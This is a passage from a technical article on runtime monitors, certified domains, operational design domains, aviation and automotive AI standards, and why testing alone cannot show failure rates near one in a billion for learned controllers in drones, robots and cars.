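For example, if B rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and the stake is 5, the score goes from 1 to 1.2. If B then falls to 0.12 with the same stake, the score drops to 1.08.

If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the score doesn't either, whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never rises on average has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. With α at 5 per cent, the alarm threshold is therefore 20.

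Cao and colleagues set the stake by dividing the sum of recent changes in B by the sum of their squares. The stake is higher when B has been rising steadily, and zero when B has mostly been falling. It can never exceed 1/B, which keeps the score from becoming negative. The weight of each change halves about every eight steps, because otherwise a fall in B early in the flight could hide a later rise.

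Noise moves B up and down, so gains and losses roughly cancel, but a model error that pushes the same way at every step makes the gains compound. The monitor thus uses the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty without estimating either. It needs no model of f, so it can also react to ice or any other effect the engineers left out, provided it makes B rise, although an alarm doesn't identify the cause.

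Engineers can also vary the threshold during a run. A threshold that starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20 by the last step prevents alarms over a brief wobble after take-off and keeps the 5 per cent guarantee. One that starts at about 7 and rises to 20 reacts sooner, but raises the limit on false alarms to 13.6 per cent. Cao and colleagues prove that no fixed schedule of thresholds avoids this trade-off, because a threshold below 20 at any step can break the 5 per cent guarantee.

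### What the monitor caught and what it missed

The first tests used simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. For comparison, Cao and colleagues included a simpler monitor that raises the alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. The table gives the results for the constant threshold of 20. The first column shows the alarm rate at the worst starting state under a valid certificate, where every alarm is false. The other columns show how many starting states had an alarm rate above 5 per cent when the certificate was invalid.

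| Monitor | Valid certificate | Valid until a new disturbance began | Wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 4.8% | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| Adaptive stakes | 0.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% |

The adaptive monitor detected trouble from many more starting states and raised fewer false alarms. But counting as a detection required only an alarm rate above 5 per cent. With the patient threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in only about 47 per cent of all runs in each of the two invalid cases.

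Stopping at the alarm also improved safety in only one of the two cases. The system with the new disturbance never left its limits. Its certificate had become invalid, so the alarms were correct, but stopping would have interrupted safe runs. The system whose certificate was wrong from the start left its limits in 42.9 per cent of runs, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent.

The last test used a robot arm under the control of π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and spoken-style instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, and it was unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. The team added faults such as rotating every movement command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. When the alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its joints. With α at 10 per cent, the 180 faulty runs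 ended as follows:

| Threshold | Limit on false alarms | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Patient | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Impatient | 27% | 10.6% |

None of the runs without a fault raised an alarm, even with the impatient threshold. The monitor added only about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

Most of the failures the monitor missed were fast, with the arm leaving the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. The monitor can miss such failures because its stake is at most 1/B, so a steady rise in B can multiply the score by no more than B's final value divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 1, the score reaches 10 at most and cannot reach an alarm threshold of 20. This limit suits a test of the certificate, since a B of 0.1 already allows a 10 per cent chance of failure and one failure is weak evidence against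 the certificate. But it makes the monitor a poor substitute for a safety filter, which has to prevent that one failure. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict danger.

Stopping the arm by locking its joints did not help it complete its task. It completed 6.7 per cent of the faulty runs without the monitor and 5.6 per cent with it. After the team used the recorded runs to correct the arm's commands, it completed 56.1 per cent and left the workspace in 0.6 per cent. A drone would need a different response, because it can't stop its motors in mid-air.

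### Monitors that estimate the danger itself

Another kind of monitor estimates the probability of a violation in the next few steps. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn such a monitor from recorded simulations. Their example is an autonomous plane approaching a runway with ground traffic that it observes only through imperfect cameras.

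They use an *interval hidden Markov model*. The true situation is one of finitely many hidden states, each producing observations with certain probabilities. The probabilities of moving between states are known only within ranges. As in the interval tables of Badings and colleagues, the ranges represent ignorance and the probabilities inside them represent randomness. The monitor calculates the risk for the worst probabilities within the ranges.

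Suppose the probability that a vehicle drives onto the runway during an approach is between 0.1 and 0.3. The camera reports a vehicle 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. If it reports one, the probability that the runway is blocked is between 33 and 66 per cent, and the monitor uses 66. More recorded approaches might narrow the range to exactly 0.2, which would lower the figure to 53 per cent, but only a better camera could reduce the remaining doubt about whether the runway is blocked.

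The learning method starts with wide ranges and narrows them as simulated runs accumulate. It then tests where the monitor's verdicts are still too uncertain and refines the model there. Skurka and colleagues prove that the process converges to the best model, and that the time to compute a verdict grows only polynomially with the number of observations. In their experiments, monitors with a learned model were safer and more accurate than monitors trained directly on the same data.

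If the ranges contain the true probabilities, this monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would. As a result, it raises more false alarms, with no fixed limit on how many. The betting monitor firmly limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Skurka and colleagues also assume that engineers can list all the states and the possible moves between them. The ranges do not cover a deer walking onto the runway, for example, if the list has no state for it.

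### When the domain should shrink

An alarm shows that something has changed, but engineers need new bounds before they can determine how much of the domain is still safe. In the example system, if new measurements show that the error in d could now be 0.2 instead of 0.05, the certified limit falls from 1.75 to 1.0. If the error bound is unchanged but the gusts have doubled to 0.2, the limit falls to 1.25. Engineers can recover the first loss, but not the second, by collecting new data inside the smaller interval.

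When the certified domain shrinks, the system may be left outside it with no way back. For example, if x is 1.5 when the error bound rises to 0.2, even full force may not stop the state from moving further out. Engineers who expect their bounds to change should therefore keep the system well inside the certified edge in normal operation, so that the controller has room to bring the state back inward if the domain shrinks.

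False alarms make this harder. Suppose the certificate has lapsed on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of those cases but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other flights. In 1,000 flights, it will give about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones. Each alarm may force a landing in an unsuitable place, and operators who see 50 false alarms are likely to ignore the next alarm. Cao and colleagues' 5 per cent guarantee applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 flights below 5 per cent, the threshold would have to rise from 20 to 20,000, and the monitor would miss more real lapses.

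### A set of states and a list of conditions

Standards define safe operation in terms of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define one for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. They then give each condition numerical boundaries, such as less than 0.25 cm per hour for light rain. During operation, the car measures these conditions, and a statistical model uses the measurements to estimate how reliable the car's object detector is.

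These boundaries came from hazard analysis and published weather categories. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then refined them by fitting simple rules to simulated drives. Engineers need to check such rules, because one published rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light, fog and sun if there isn't much rain.

The certified domain and the operational design domain answer different questions:

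| | Certified domain | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|
| Consists of | States, such as speed and distance to a wall | Conditions, such as wind, rain and load |
| Usual origin | A proof, from bounds on model error and noise | An analysis of hazards |
| Response on leaving it | The backup controller takes over | The vehicle ends the trip or switches to a restricted mode |

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs both. A drone flying at 10 m/s in calm air with a light parcel meets every condition on the list, but it will crash if a wall is 5 metres ahead. The certificate also does not cover flight in a storm, even if the drone is in a safe state, hovering far from any obstacle. The list of conditions supplies the assumptions for the proof, such as the strongest gust it has to cover.

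In aviation, the learned component may need its own list of operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how to specify an operating domain for the whole system and a separate design domain for its machine-learning component. For example, a drone might be approved for winds of up to 12 m/s but use its learned controller only up to 8 m/s. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues set out to define such domains rigorously for aircraft in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023).

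### What the standards ask for in 2026

For cars, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that occurs without any part breaking, for example because a camera can't see through fog. Gansch and Adee describe the central requirement of its forerunner, ISO/PAS 21448, as sufficiently reducing unknown unsafe scenarios. That comes close to a requirement to reduce ontological uncertainty, although a count of unknown scenarios is hard to verify. SAE International's newer *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers ways to test machine learning in vehicles but contains no mandatory requirements.

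The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) summarised its approach for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific authorities. Developers have to show that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". EASA suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The summary doesn't mention epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

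These requirements are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency has not yet responded to them and plans a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a third version of its guidance for consultation. This version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training behind many learned controllers) and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

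The industry standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, because two organisations are writing it together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue in three ways:

- Engineers must train the model beforehand on labelled examples, so reinforcement learning has to wait for a second issue.
- The model must not change after deployment.
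- It may serve only functions up to assurance level C, which excludes those whose failure would be most dangerous.

The presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, with a target of June 2027. The standard still seems to be unpublished.

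A drone that enlarges its own domain in flight would break the second condition, and a controller that keeps an aircraft in the air would probably break the third. The caution is understandable, but the first issue therefore gives no route to approval for most methods that separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The draft also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or not, so it leaves little room for a certificate that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

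### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion

For the most critical functions, such as flight control, aviation permits a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. If n independent trials produce no failure, engineers can be 99 per cent confident that the failure probability per trial is below p once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

For p = 10⁻⁹, n is about 4.6 billion. If each trial is an hour of flight, that is 525,000 years, or more than 50 years for a fleet of 10,000 drones flying continuously. A single failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours, and a software update restarts the count.

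Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, nevertheless propose to certify neural networks by statistics. In their scheme, a public authority first fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the certificate covers. The developer then checks whether the network meets that standard:

1. Choose an input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and create many slightly disturbed copies.
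2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a bell curve, and transform them if they don't.
4. Use the fitted bell curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause an error.
5. Repeat for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

Separating the first stage from the second is a good idea, because how much risk to accept is a political decision that engineers often make without saying so. The calculation is much less convincing at 10⁻⁹. On a bell curve, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the average, where a test with thousands of copies has no data. The check in step 3 shows that the middle of the distribution looks right. If one disturbed image in a million behaves differently and causes an error, a test with 10,000 copies has a 99 per cent chance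 of missing it, and the true failure rate is a thousand times too high.

On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method's estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact values, but 1 per cent is ten million times the permitted failure probability. The margin in step 5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl present as a way to calculate the sample size in advance. Reducing that margin to 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples under the one-sided formula, 500 million times as many as the direct count above.

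Levy and Perl also compare an error rate per image with a limit per hour in their example, a camera system for emergency braking. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If any one error could cause an accident, the limit per image would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and do not certify a real system. They accept that the guarantee fails if the scores don't follow a bell curve. For conditions outside the certified range, they too rely on a monitor that triggers a fallback manoeuvre.

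The Simplex architecture reduces the testing needed to show very low failure rates. Suppose the learned controller gets into trouble at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in at most one in a million of those cases. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is at most one failure per billion hours. Engineers could test the first figure in about 4,600 failure-free hours and the second in 4.6 million simulated emergencies, which is feasible if the simulator is accurate. But independence is a strong assumption. Ice on the rotors could both cause the emergency and disable the backup, and tests in a simulator that doesn't model ice would not reveal this.
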